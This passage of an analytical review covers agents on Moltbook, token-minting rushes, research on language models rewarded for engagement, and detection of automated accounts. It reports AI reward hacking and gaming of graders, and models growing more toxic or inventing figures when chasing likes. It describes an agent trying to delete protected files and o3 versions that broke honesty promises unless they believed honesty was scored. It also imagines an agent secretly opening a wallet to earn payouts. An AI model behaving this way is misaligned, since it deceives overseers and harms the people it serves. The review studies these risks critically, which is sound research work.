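The human-influenced share rose by half within a week, partly because accounts that looked regular over a few days looked less regular over two weeks. The revision also left out 82 per cent of accounts because they had posted fewer than five times. Most accounts seem to have been active too briefly to show any posting pattern. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was two and a half minutes.

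### The shutdown

Li checked the classification using the aftermath of the security breach, which forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. The site then reset every agent's access key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected the agents that people directed closely to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent of accounts overall.

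The outage itself may have produced much of this large difference. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, and its record contained ten of these gaps plus the 44-hour one, its coefficient would be 1.51. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though nobody had done anything except reconnect it. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but not this long one. An account that had posted before the outage and came back quickly would therefore tend to look irregular, whoever was directing it.

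Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent with its stated length of 44 hours. Li puts the start at 17:35 on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. A restart on 2 February would give 44 hours. Price and colleagues' data also points to that day, because they recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, which would have been impossible if the site had been offline. If Li's program used the later date, the six-hour test began a day after the agents had started to return.

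Li also gives incompatible accounts of what happened next, saying both that human-influenced agents returned first and that heartbeat agents resumed before people did. Li uses the second account to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart. But the earlier period included the outage, which could have made many regular agents look irregular. Li wrote the study in under three weeks with a great deal of help from AI tools, and warned that errors might remain.

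In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have promotional content and owners with no followers on X. In the revision, neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing. That left the weak evidence from the shutdown as the main support for the method.

### Four busy commenters

Li has stronger evidence of automation for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32 per cent) in the first version's data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four from a script.

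The accounts very likely shared a script, but their comments varied more than those of ordinary commenters, which suggests that a language model wrote them from a range of prompts. The script could have chosen which posts to comment on and when, while the model wrote the comments. This would be a scripted pipeline like those on X, even though it ran on a site for agents.

The four accounts' share of all comments on Moltbook probably differed from the 32 per cent in Li's sample. Ayan later counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, more than ten times as many as Li's first version had for the whole period, so Li's sample may have over- or under-represented the four accounts. In the comments Li collected from the following days, their share was only 0.5 per cent.

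It isn't clear what the operator gained. The accounts usually commented within minutes on posts that had few votes, where their comments would be easy to see. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them also published posts with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, although it counted only 27,269 active agents at the time. Another account had described a flaw that let a program cast many votes at once, so somebody may have faked these scores. Moltbook paid nothing for votes, but an operator might have wanted attention or been testing a tool.

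Li's main measure would have done little to expose these accounts, because it uses the timing of posts and ignores comments. The 12-second gaps are a separate signal, one of several that investigators use to find accounts with a common operator.

### What timing cannot tell

Even an accurate coefficient would not show whether a model had decided to post. A simple script that publishes the same minting claim every four hours has a coefficient close to zero, so Li's method would classify it as autonomous. The script does run without human intervention, but it contains no model that could choose anything.

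Li sorted posts by similarity and found one group of 156 that contained "CLAW Mint" discussions. In that group, 64 per cent of posts came from accounts with regular timing, which Li classed as autonomous. But minting needs only a fixed line of text, so a timer and a template would explain regular minting at least as well as an agent that kept deciding to mint.

Irregular timing is just as ambiguous. A script that runs once a day and publishes five claims 15 seconds apart would have a coefficient of about 2, which puts it firmly among the human-influenced accounts even though no person is involved after the first day. An agent that posts only when it finds something interesting would also be irregular, and this kind of discretion distinguishes an agent from a script.

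The speed of posting suggests that many accounts ignored the heartbeat. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14,122 of 34,905 posting accounts exceeded ten posts an hour. Most accounts published fewer than ten posts in all, so many of these rates must come from short bursts. Still, an agent that posted once every four hours would never come near that rate.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the time of day instead and found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They took this as a sign that people ran most of the agents interactively. This is plausible, but an unattended agent on a laptop would follow the same pattern if its owner switched the laptop off at night.

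### Who chose to mint

Ayan infers, without having seen the operators' instructions, that minting spread as operators configured their agents to take part. Much of the evidence fits this. Most minting accounts never published anything else, whereas an agent that had come to Moltbook to talk and discovered minting there would probably have left at least one ordinary post. The tokens were also useful only to somebody with a wallet, and earlier minting rushes had not needed agents.

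One of the busiest crypto accounts that Zhang and colleagues found was named HK_CLAW_Minter, so whoever registered it presumably already had minting in mind. They also found an identical CLAW claim posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and treated this as one coordinated operation. The repetition is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because MBC-20 claims have fixed wording, and two strangers who each wanted 100 CLAW would post the same line.

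Moltbook shows how quickly a reward from outsiders can dominate a site's traffic. Within two weeks of its launch, most of the forum's traffic was claims for tokens, which outside developers had made possible with a few commands and an indexer. The developers did not need Moltbook's permission, and Moltbook had no payout to cut off. A platform that hosts agents may therefore have to watch for rewards that other people attach to its posts, as X did when it banned InfoFi apps.

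The case provides much less evidence that models seek rewards themselves, because the same line of code would appear on the site in any of three situations. An operator could have told the agent to mint CLAW. An operator could have told it to earn whatever it could, and the model could have chosen minting as the method. Or the agent could have had no instruction about money and copied the posts it saw, since nearly every new post on 9 February was a minting claim. Even then, it might have been imitating those posts rather than trying to obtain tokens.

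Ayan found 2,580 accounts that had published an ordinary post before their first token transaction. If any agents started minting without being told to, they are probably among these. But an operator could also have heard about the rush and changed an agent's instructions after it had begun posting. Telling which happened would require the agents' prompts and logs.

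## How models behave when rewarded for attention

In their own experiments, researchers write the model's instructions, decide what earns a reward and keep every output. They can therefore check, for example, whether a model starts provoking people because provocation is rewarded, even though its instructions never mention it. Nobody could tell this from the posts on Moltbook.

There are two ways to reward a model for attention. One is to put the results of earlier attempts in the prompt, which affects what the model writes next but leaves the model itself unchanged. The other is to train the model on those results, which changes how it behaves from then on.

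### Rewriting tweets for engagement

In the 2024 paper *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and three colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 revise tweets repeatedly to win more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another test, an agent running GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task. "In-context" means that the behaviour develops through the text a model reads while it works, not through training.

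Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the tweet experiment and tested a remedy. They define in-context reward hacking with two scores: H for how well the agent's actions so far serve the user's request, and S for how safe those actions are. The agent is hacking the reward if, at some later step t:

H(t) > H(1) and S(t) < S(1)

It has become more useful and less safe since its first step. For the tweets, H is engagement, and S falls as toxicity rises.

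Each model revised tweets on set topics over several rounds, and Wan and colleagues measured how many of these series tended to rise in toxicity. If revision had no effect, toxicity would rise in about half of the series by chance.

| Model | No safeguard | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
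| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

Without a safeguard, toxicity rose in well over half of the series for three of the models. For GPT-3.5, it rose in close to half, but Wan and colleagues found a significant rise there too when they accounted for the strength of each trend.

Goal Priority, an older defence, prompts the model to put safety before the task. LCO, the new remedy, has two stages. The model first lists three to five safety rules specific to the task and adds them to its instructions. It then writes several candidate tweets, combines the least toxic ones and rewrites the most toxic. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances effectiveness and safety, and the system stops if every candidate breaks the rules.

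With LCO, GPT-4's tweets became less toxic more often than they became more toxic, but the simpler Goal Priority prompt worked better on GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Most of LCO's benefit seems to come from its first stage, the list of rules. For GPT-4, the rules alone reduced the share of tweets that became more toxic to 42 per cent, while generating and selecting candidates without the rules reduced it only to 61 per cent.

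Goodhart's law also applies to the remedy, because LCO selects tweets using toxicity scores from Perspective, a Google service. If Wan and colleagues also used Perspective to measure the results, some of the improvement may come from hostile tweets that Perspective scores too low.

Estimated engagement kept rising under LCO, which suggests that the increase did not depend on hostility. But GPT-3.5 made those estimates, and real readers might have reacted differently. An operator would also have little reason to use LCO, since it requires more model calls and earns the operator nothing. In tests on other tasks, a version with three candidates needed about 24 calls per task instead of five, though these still cost little.

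Operators on TikTok copy clips that have already succeeded, and Wan and colleagues tested a similar process with competing agents. After each round, GPT-3.5 chose the most engaging tweet, and every agent saw it before writing the next one. Toxicity rose in 69 per cent of GPT-4's series, a slightly smaller share than when it worked alone, so competition did not make rising toxicity more common.

Wan and colleagues also tested agents with simulated tools, in tasks where a mistake could leak private data or lose money. GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 22 per cent of runs without a safeguard. With the LCO safeguard, they report a rate of 7 per cent in their main results but 0.7 per cent in a later comparison, and do not explain the difference. GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 10 to 32 per cent when the simulator allowed up to two tool errors, then fell to 8 per cent with up to three, perhaps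 because the agent gave up. GPT-4 showed no such rise. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

### Training on simulated likes

El and Zou (2025) used the second method in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please a simulated audience. They call competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty or safety "Moloch's bargain".

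In the social media experiment, the model received a news article and wrote two posts about it. Its instructions were to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, each of whom read both posts and chose one to like. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the post with more likes. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the 20 people had thought of the posts. They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

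After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. The margin above an even split is the 7.5 per cent "engagement boost" in the study's summary. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent (from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024), an increase of 188.6 per cent.

"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a figure in the post that did not appear in the article. In one case, the article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. The check would miss an invented quotation, and it would flag a correct figure that came from elsewhere. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 posts. Twenty posts is a small sample for testing a measure with such low rates, because wrongly flagging one accurate post in 50 would by itself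 produce a rate of about 2 per cent.

Llama's posts became more accurate with training. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. The results of all eight training runs are mixed:

| Model | Audience | Training | Gain in share of choices (points) | Posts with invented figures |
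|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | Winners only | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen | Biographies | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | Winners only | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama | Biographies | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Winners only | 2.4 | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Text feedback | 5.7 | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographics | Winners only | 5.1 | 5.86% → 4.39% |
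| Llama | Demographics | Text feedback | 5.8 | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Every run made posts more popular, but only three, all with Qwen, increased the share of posts with invented figures. Llama gained 5.8 points with the second audience, and its accuracy improved slightly.

Before Qwen had learned from either audience, its rate was 1.66 per cent in one set of tests and 2.70 per cent in the other. The difference probably reflects chance variation in what the model wrote. The final rate of 4.79 per cent is an increase of 189 per cent from the lower starting rate, but 77 per cent from the higher one. The study's error margins don't seem to cover this variation, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times.

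El and Zou found a more consistent effect when they trained the models to write campaign speeches and sales pitches. Populist language in the speeches increased in all eight runs, as did misrepresentation in the pitches, although some of the increases were small. Their summary makes the election results harder to interpret because it pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent in the run that produced the gain in votes, but barely changed when the demographic audience judged the speeches.

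One likely reason for the invented figures is that the simulated users saw the two posts but not the article. A precise death toll can make a post look better informed, and they could not tell it was wrong. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

An operator would need little computing power to copy this method, since one training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. The operator could also replace the simulated audience with likes from real posts. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task but accepted the social media one. That training had little effect. With the biographical audience, one training method raised the model's share of choices by 1.7 points and the other lowered it by 1 point.

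### How well simulated audiences stand in for real ones

El and Zou tested one of their simulated results on people by showing 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products. Llama wrote one description in each pair before sales training and the other after it. The participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, though the margin of error is larger than the study suggests because each person made about 24 of the choices. El and Zou did not run this test on the social media posts.

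The simulated users also had to like one of two posts. On a real platform, people scroll past most posts, so a post has to make them stop before they will like it. A model trained on real engagement might therefore learn to write more startling openings than one trained on forced choices.

The sample biographies of the simulated people include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. It is hard to know how much GPT-4o-mini's choices reflected these characters rather than its own habits. El and Zou suggest that a simulated audience may prefer posts whose style resembles its own.

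*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) created a more realistic audience by using a Qwen model to simulate 558 users based on real accounts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to X. Each user saw 7 to 33 posts at a time, with their likes and reshares, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

The simulated users' engagement changed with the number of posts available, as one would expect of people with limited attention. It also changed with the prompt's description of normal behaviour, such as a statement that about 80 per cent of reactions were likes. The effect of a post's existing popularity varied with the circumstances. Peng and colleagues warn that such similarities to human behaviour do not show that a model reacts for the same reasons as a person. They cite earlier work in which simulations exaggerated the effects found in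 human studies.

The prompt's influence is also a problem for El and Zou's experiment. If a sentence about what other users do can change a simulated audience's reactions, a different prompt might have favoured different posts and led the models to learn different habits. The experiment still shows that training on an audience's approval can make a model break an explicit instruction to stay factual, but it cannot show how often this would happen to a model trained on likes from X.

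### Finding loopholes without being asked

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies models rewarded for doing well under a set of rules rather than for pleasing an audience. Its test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated institutions. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed, 20 have loopholes the researchers planted, and 20 retell the planted cases in fictional worlds.

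The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and scores the plan. Training then makes high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a new rule, called a patch, to the model's prompt to try to close it. Any later plan that breaks the patch gets no reward. The prompt never includes an instruction to look for loopholes.

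In one case the model had to plan a cheap flight, earning one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. It proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city with a layover at the traveller's real destination and getting off there, because such a ticket can cost less than one to the destination itself. It also advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final city, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from these bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten rule changes that Liu and colleagues listed for this case.

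Across the real regulations, the trained model found 61 per cent of the known loopholes, while four other models found between 46 and 52 per cent. Of the trained model's strategies, 91 per cent matched a real patch. In a simulated social media engagement environment, its best score was about 25 times the 720 points that repeated prompting achieved without training. These points do not measure views by real people.

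Training was not the main source of this ability. When Liu and colleagues gave the untrained model the same number of attempts, it found 54 per cent of the real loopholes. In the fictional worlds, it did better than the trained model, with 61 per cent against 52. The untrained model may have remembered some of the real loopholes from news reports and policy documents, but memory is less likely to explain its results in the fictional worlds.

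An operator might therefore need only an ordinary model and a copy of a platform's payout rules. Refusals would do little to prevent this. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes, but they almost never refused when asked to maximise a score, even though their plans used loopholes. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it recognised only 37 per cent as exploitative.

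Patches and penalties slowed the model's search for loopholes but did not stop it. Penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. In three high-stakes cases, the most effective of several changes to the training method reduced the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five institutions. The highest scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes throughout. Many patches banned the visible form of a trick without changing why it was rewarded, so the model could continue using the trick and describe it in words that complied with the patch.

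However, these later strategies often scored poorly. A platform would care more about how much money it was losing than about how many loopholes remained, so the patches may have worked better than the number of loopholes suggests.

The models only wrote plans, and no real institution had a chance to notice and respond, so Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage. The results are also evidence of reward hacking in a model whose prompt contained the scoring system. They do not show whether a model would look for a reward that was not part of its task.

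### Testing whether the model itself seeks reward

A model whose goal is to help its user behaves the same way as one whose goal is a high score, as long as helping the user earns the high score. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the two goals conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training.

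They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a habit that training reinforced does not count by itself. El and Zou's Qwen may have invented figures only because posts with figures had won, without representing the audience's likes as a goal.

Telling the model what the grader wants would not work well, because capable models may recognise the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example, and wrote its code to suit the user. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that treated the false claim about what the grader wants as common knowledge.

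They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. For the other, they reversed the preferences. Neither style is better, so if the first copy uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is siding with the grader. The measure is:

gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers single marks)

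The documents need to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials, they described only one party, and models assumed that the others shared its preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

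They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent if they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

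The late version already broke its promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned from any of the documents. The larger change was therefore the fall to 9 per cent, which suggests the model became honest largely because it believed honesty would score well. Such a model could pass a safety test and then behave differently when it expected a different kind of grader or none.

Højmark and colleagues also compared preferences for coding styles across 14 sets of programming tasks. The tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, while choices between users, developers and the law changed much less, so the later versions were probably not just more responsive to documents of any kind. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average gap in favour of the grader even more, from 33 to 86 points.

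The o3 versions came from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, so they were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find it. One failed replication from a training course does not overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

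Newer theoretical work examines why the tendency spreads in some cases. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should win out over habits that earn high rewards without thought about reward. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

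Adding an exact figure to a news post might earn likes, but it will not help a model fix a program or book a flight. Working out what the grader rewards can help with all three tasks, so varied training reinforces it more often than the narrower habit. In the simplified model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. If this is right, a model trained only on likes would be more likely to learn narrow habits that attract likes than a general tendency to seek reward.

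Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied social media accounts.

### From the laboratory to deployed agents

A model that seeks reward in training would not necessarily care about engagement payments. The late o3 version responded to beliefs about a grader that scored its work, and a grader's score is different from advertising revenue paid into an operator's bank account. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. The connection would be closer if a developer had trained the model on engagement, or if the operator gave an agent its daily earnings as a performance score.

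Researchers could test this by adapting the method to two copies of an agent that runs a social media account, both with the same instructions. One copy would learn from documents that its grader rewards views while its operator wants accurate posts. The other would learn that its grader rewards accurate posts while its operator wants views. If the first copy published more false or provocative posts than the second, it would be putting what its grader rewards ahead of what its operator wants. Researchers could also make a payout scheme available without mentioning it in the instructions and see whether either copy joined.

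A convincing case outside the laboratory would need similar evidence. The agent would have a job unrelated to making money from posts, such as answering customers' questions. Its logs would record it finding a payment scheme, joining it and posting to earn money, with nothing in its instructions or its operator's messages suggesting this.

People set up the documented operations on X and TikTok to make money, so these are not cases of an agent that started farming engagement on its own. Moltbook's minting agents come closer, but it is unclear whether any of them began minting on their own. The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that it never happens, because readers could not tell such an agent's account from any other farmed account.

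An agent would also find some schemes much easier to join than others. It would probably need a person's help to pass X's identity check, and that person would then learn about the plan. A scheme that pays in tokens may require only a crypto wallet, which a program can create by itself. An operator may therefore discover the first clear case by reading an agent's logs and finding a wallet that nobody asked the agent to open.

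## Detecting automated accounts

An operator can read an agent's logs, but everyone else has to infer automation from less direct evidence. Researchers can examine what an account writes, how it behaves and whom it interacts with, or bait it into replying. Platforms can also use private data such as login and payment records.

| Approach | What it observes | Main cost | How it fails | How well researchers have measured it |
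|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detectors | Wording of posts | Regular retraining | Misses short or unfamiliar text, and flags people who draft with a model | Many tests, but few on recent real accounts |
| Behaviour and networks | Account history, timing, and who reacts to whom | Access to platform data | Confuses busy people with bots | Mostly old samples and simulations |
| Traps | Replies to bait posts | Sorting the replies by hand | Misses accounts that ignore the bait | One detailed study of 30 days on X in 2024 |
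| Platform classifiers | All of these, plus devices, logins and payments | Staff, computing and appeals | One mistake can affect many users at once | X has published no error rates for its 2026 removals |

### How detectors score text

Many text detectors use one language model to look for the work of another. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word and, when generating text, mostly picks a likely one. People use unlikely words more often. A detector can therefore run a finished post through a model and average the logarithms of the probabilities:

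score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of words, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. A higher score suggests that a machine wrote the post. DetectGPT, a more elaborate method, makes several slightly reworded copies of the post and checks how far their scores fall below the original's, because a model's own wording tends to score higher than small variations on it. Methods like these don't need to be trained on examples of human-written and machine-written posts.

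Short replies are hard to classify because they contain few words to average. Suppose that human posts average −3.0 on this scale and machine-written posts −2.5, and that single words vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the words varied independently, the average over a 16-word reply would have a standard deviation of about 0.63, which is larger than the 0.5 gap between the two averages. Given one reply of each kind, the detector would correctly identify the machine-written one only 71 per cent of the time. With 400-word replies, the standard deviation would fall to 0.13, and the detector would almost always identify the right one.

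Researchers call this chance of ranking a random pair correctly the AUC, or area under the curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He et al., 2025) tested how well seven of these methods could distinguish English posts on Chirper.ai from posts by people on Mastodon, another social network. Chirper.ai is a site like X where people describe a character and a model posts as that character. The best method reached an AUC of only 0.667. The same methods had scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 higher in earlier tests on news articles, encyclopedia paragraphs and stories.

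Three of the seven detectors, including DetectGPT, did worse than guessing. One of them had an AUC of 0.37, which reversing its verdicts would raise to 0.63. That method relies on machine-written text being more predictable than human text, which apparently wasn't true of these posts.

Longer posts helped some methods, but the results for all seven converged on about 0.6. Length therefore can't be the only problem, and the difference between human and machine text on these sites must also be small, at least as this test measured it. The scoring model, GPT-2 XL, may be partly responsible, because it dates from 2019 and may poorly approximate the probabilities newer models assign to text. The Mastodon posts came from 2024, so people may also have written some of them with a chatbot's help.

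### Detectors trained on imitations

A detector can also learn from examples. To produce them, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had models impersonate real users of Reddit and Telegram. The model received a description of the user, the thread the user had answered and, in some cases, similar threads from the user's past, then wrote a reply about as long as the real one. The resulting dataset has roughly 264,000 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages.

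The best detector trained on these pairs reached an AUC of 0.969 on single messages by other users. Its AUC was 0.92 for messages under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150.

The results were much worse on real accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues used the Twitter bots that Yang and a colleague had identified from chatbot refusals in their posts, and the best AUC for a single post was 0.722. Performance fell more because the text came from an unfamiliar source than because the posts were short. Labeling errors may explain some of the drop, since a bot account may also publish posts that no model wrote.

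Averaging the scores of all an account's posts greatly improved detection, raising the AUC to about 0.97 with 20 posts per account and 0.989 with all available posts. Each post is weak evidence, but averaging partly cancels out the errors. However, these bots had accidentally revealed themselves in 2023, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors may struggle with more advanced ones. In their data, text was harder to detect if it came from the larger of two models or from a model that had seen the user's earlier conversations.

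Averages can also hide partial automation. If a person writes four out of every five posts and a reply tool writes the rest, the account's average score moves only a fifth of the way towards a bot's. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that also records an account's highest score and the share of its posts that score above a threshold, which should make such accounts easier to notice.

Other recent tests had similar results. *EnsemJudge* (2026) reports that detection in Chinese text improved with length up to about 500 characters and hardly at all beyond that. Training a separate detector on short texts helped considerably. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), three existing detectors caught about three-quarters of texts that models had tailored to particular groups and social platforms. That figure does not measure how many human texts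 the detectors would wrongly flag.

Even a perfect text detector could misjudge whether an account is automated. It would flag a person who drafts replies with a browser extension and approves each one, but miss a script that copies headlines, as X said the London bitcoin accounts did. Human reviewers would not help much if they saw only the text of the flagged posts. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research in which people recognised machine-written text with an accuracy of 50 to 55 per cent, little better than chance.

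### Account history

Operators can't change the date an account opened, unlike the wording of its posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested a detector that used only an account's age, activity, followers, profile settings and name. On 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts, this detector reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used the wording of the profile and one post.

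Katyal then altered the bots' posts to make them look more human, for instance by removing surplus links and hashtags. The text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The other detector's AUC hardly changed, as expected, because it did not analyze the posts. The result is useful mainly for showing how well that detector could perform without them.

The accounts in this sample were unusually easy to classify, though. Twitter had verified 46 per cent of the human accounts but only 1 per cent of the bots. The human accounts had also gained an average of 741 followers a day, so some must have belonged to celebrities. The data seem to date from 2018 or earlier, when Twitter gave verification badges to notable people. X now sells badges by subscription, and every account in its payout scheme has to subscribe, so a badge no longer distinguishes accounts that farm payments from other creators.

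*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that tests like this inflate performance because they compare bots with randomly chosen people. It recommends comparing them with genuine users who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. This would be a much fairer test for a payout scheme, whose honest members often post all day.

Account age is still useful because buying an old account or waiting for a new one to mature reduces or delays an operator's profit. But relying heavily on age would penalise genuine newcomers, as Kaito's rules could.

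Outside researchers have lost much of the data they once used to detect automated accounts. Botometer, a bot-detection service, used about a thousand features of an account's posts, connections and timing, but it stopped checking accounts in July 2023 after Twitter, now X, restricted access to the platform's data. Elmas has since used Botometer's old logs to test whether public suspicion is a useful signal. X had suspended 22.3 per cent of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9 per cent of all checked accounts.

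Users' suspicion is therefore some evidence that an account is automated, and the platform can collect it through user reports with very little effort. But X had not suspended most of these accounts, and people often had political reasons for checking them. In one day, 217 people checked Elon Musk's account, the highest daily number for any account.

### Timing and networks

Accounts run by one operator can be detected as a group even if each looks normal alone. They may reply to the same posts within seconds, stop posting at the same time, or react mostly to one another. These signals require less guesswork than the regularity of a single account's posts, which Li measured on Moltbook with the coefficient of variation.

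Mutual engagement is particularly relevant to paid accounts. Suppose two accounts each receive 10,000 likes in a month, one from 6,000 people and the other from 100 accounts that it likes in return. The second pattern deserves a closer look, but it is not proof. Fans of a pop group who repost one another all day could produce a similar pattern, and Elmas describes fan accounts as the group that may most resemble the popular image of a bot.

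An operator can weaken the pattern that network detection relies on by mixing in real readers or using more accounts. Both require money or effort, so network detection can make farming less profitable even when it doesn't catch every operator.

Researchers know little about what networks of model-driven accounts look like on real platforms, so some have simulated them. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) invented a quarrel over a song contest and used GPT-4.1-mini to write 77,037 posts for 45,745 accounts. They compared the result with data from about 200 million real X users.

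The simulated accounts formed separate star-shaped clusters, as real political bots often do, but the numerical measures of their networks matched neither real bots nor people. They used almost no emotional words and no swear words, but about twice as many first-person pronouns as real accounts and more than three times as many hashtags. An existing bot detector gave them an average score of 0.36 out of 1, so it would have missed many of them.

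Some of these differences come from the simulation's own rules. Ng and Carley's program decided who interacted with whom, using a formula that favoured accounts in the same community or with the same message, and the model wrote the text. When they made some interactions random, the network looked more realistic. When they asked the model for more emotion, its posts became more emotional, though still less so than real ones. A detector trained to look for star shapes and flat language might therefore work poorly outside this simulation.

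Chirper.ai is a less artificial comparison because its agents ran on a public site. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent's contacts were less likely to follow one another than a Mastodon user's were, but that 76 per cent of the agents belonged to a single group in which a chain of follows linked each member to every other, compared with 26 per cent of Mastodon users. However, an operator on X places a few accounts among millions of people, so humans would choose most of the connections in the network around them.

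### What BotSim can test

For *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the activity of 1,907 Reddit users in six news forums, then added 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o-mini with instructions to spread disinformation. The bots chose which posts to answer and had profiles modelled on those of real users.

One text-based detector classified 50.8 per cent of the accounts correctly. Two-thirds of the accounts were human, so labelling every account human would have been more accurate. Detectors that used profile data classified up to 77.5 per cent correctly. The best result, 89.9 per cent, came from a graph neural network, which classifies each account partly by its connections to others.

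This seems to support network detection, but the simulation contained a clue that real platforms would not. Qiao and colleagues collected the human posts beforehand, so the bots could reply to people but never receive a reply from one. A network detector could therefore learn that any account with a reply from a person was human.

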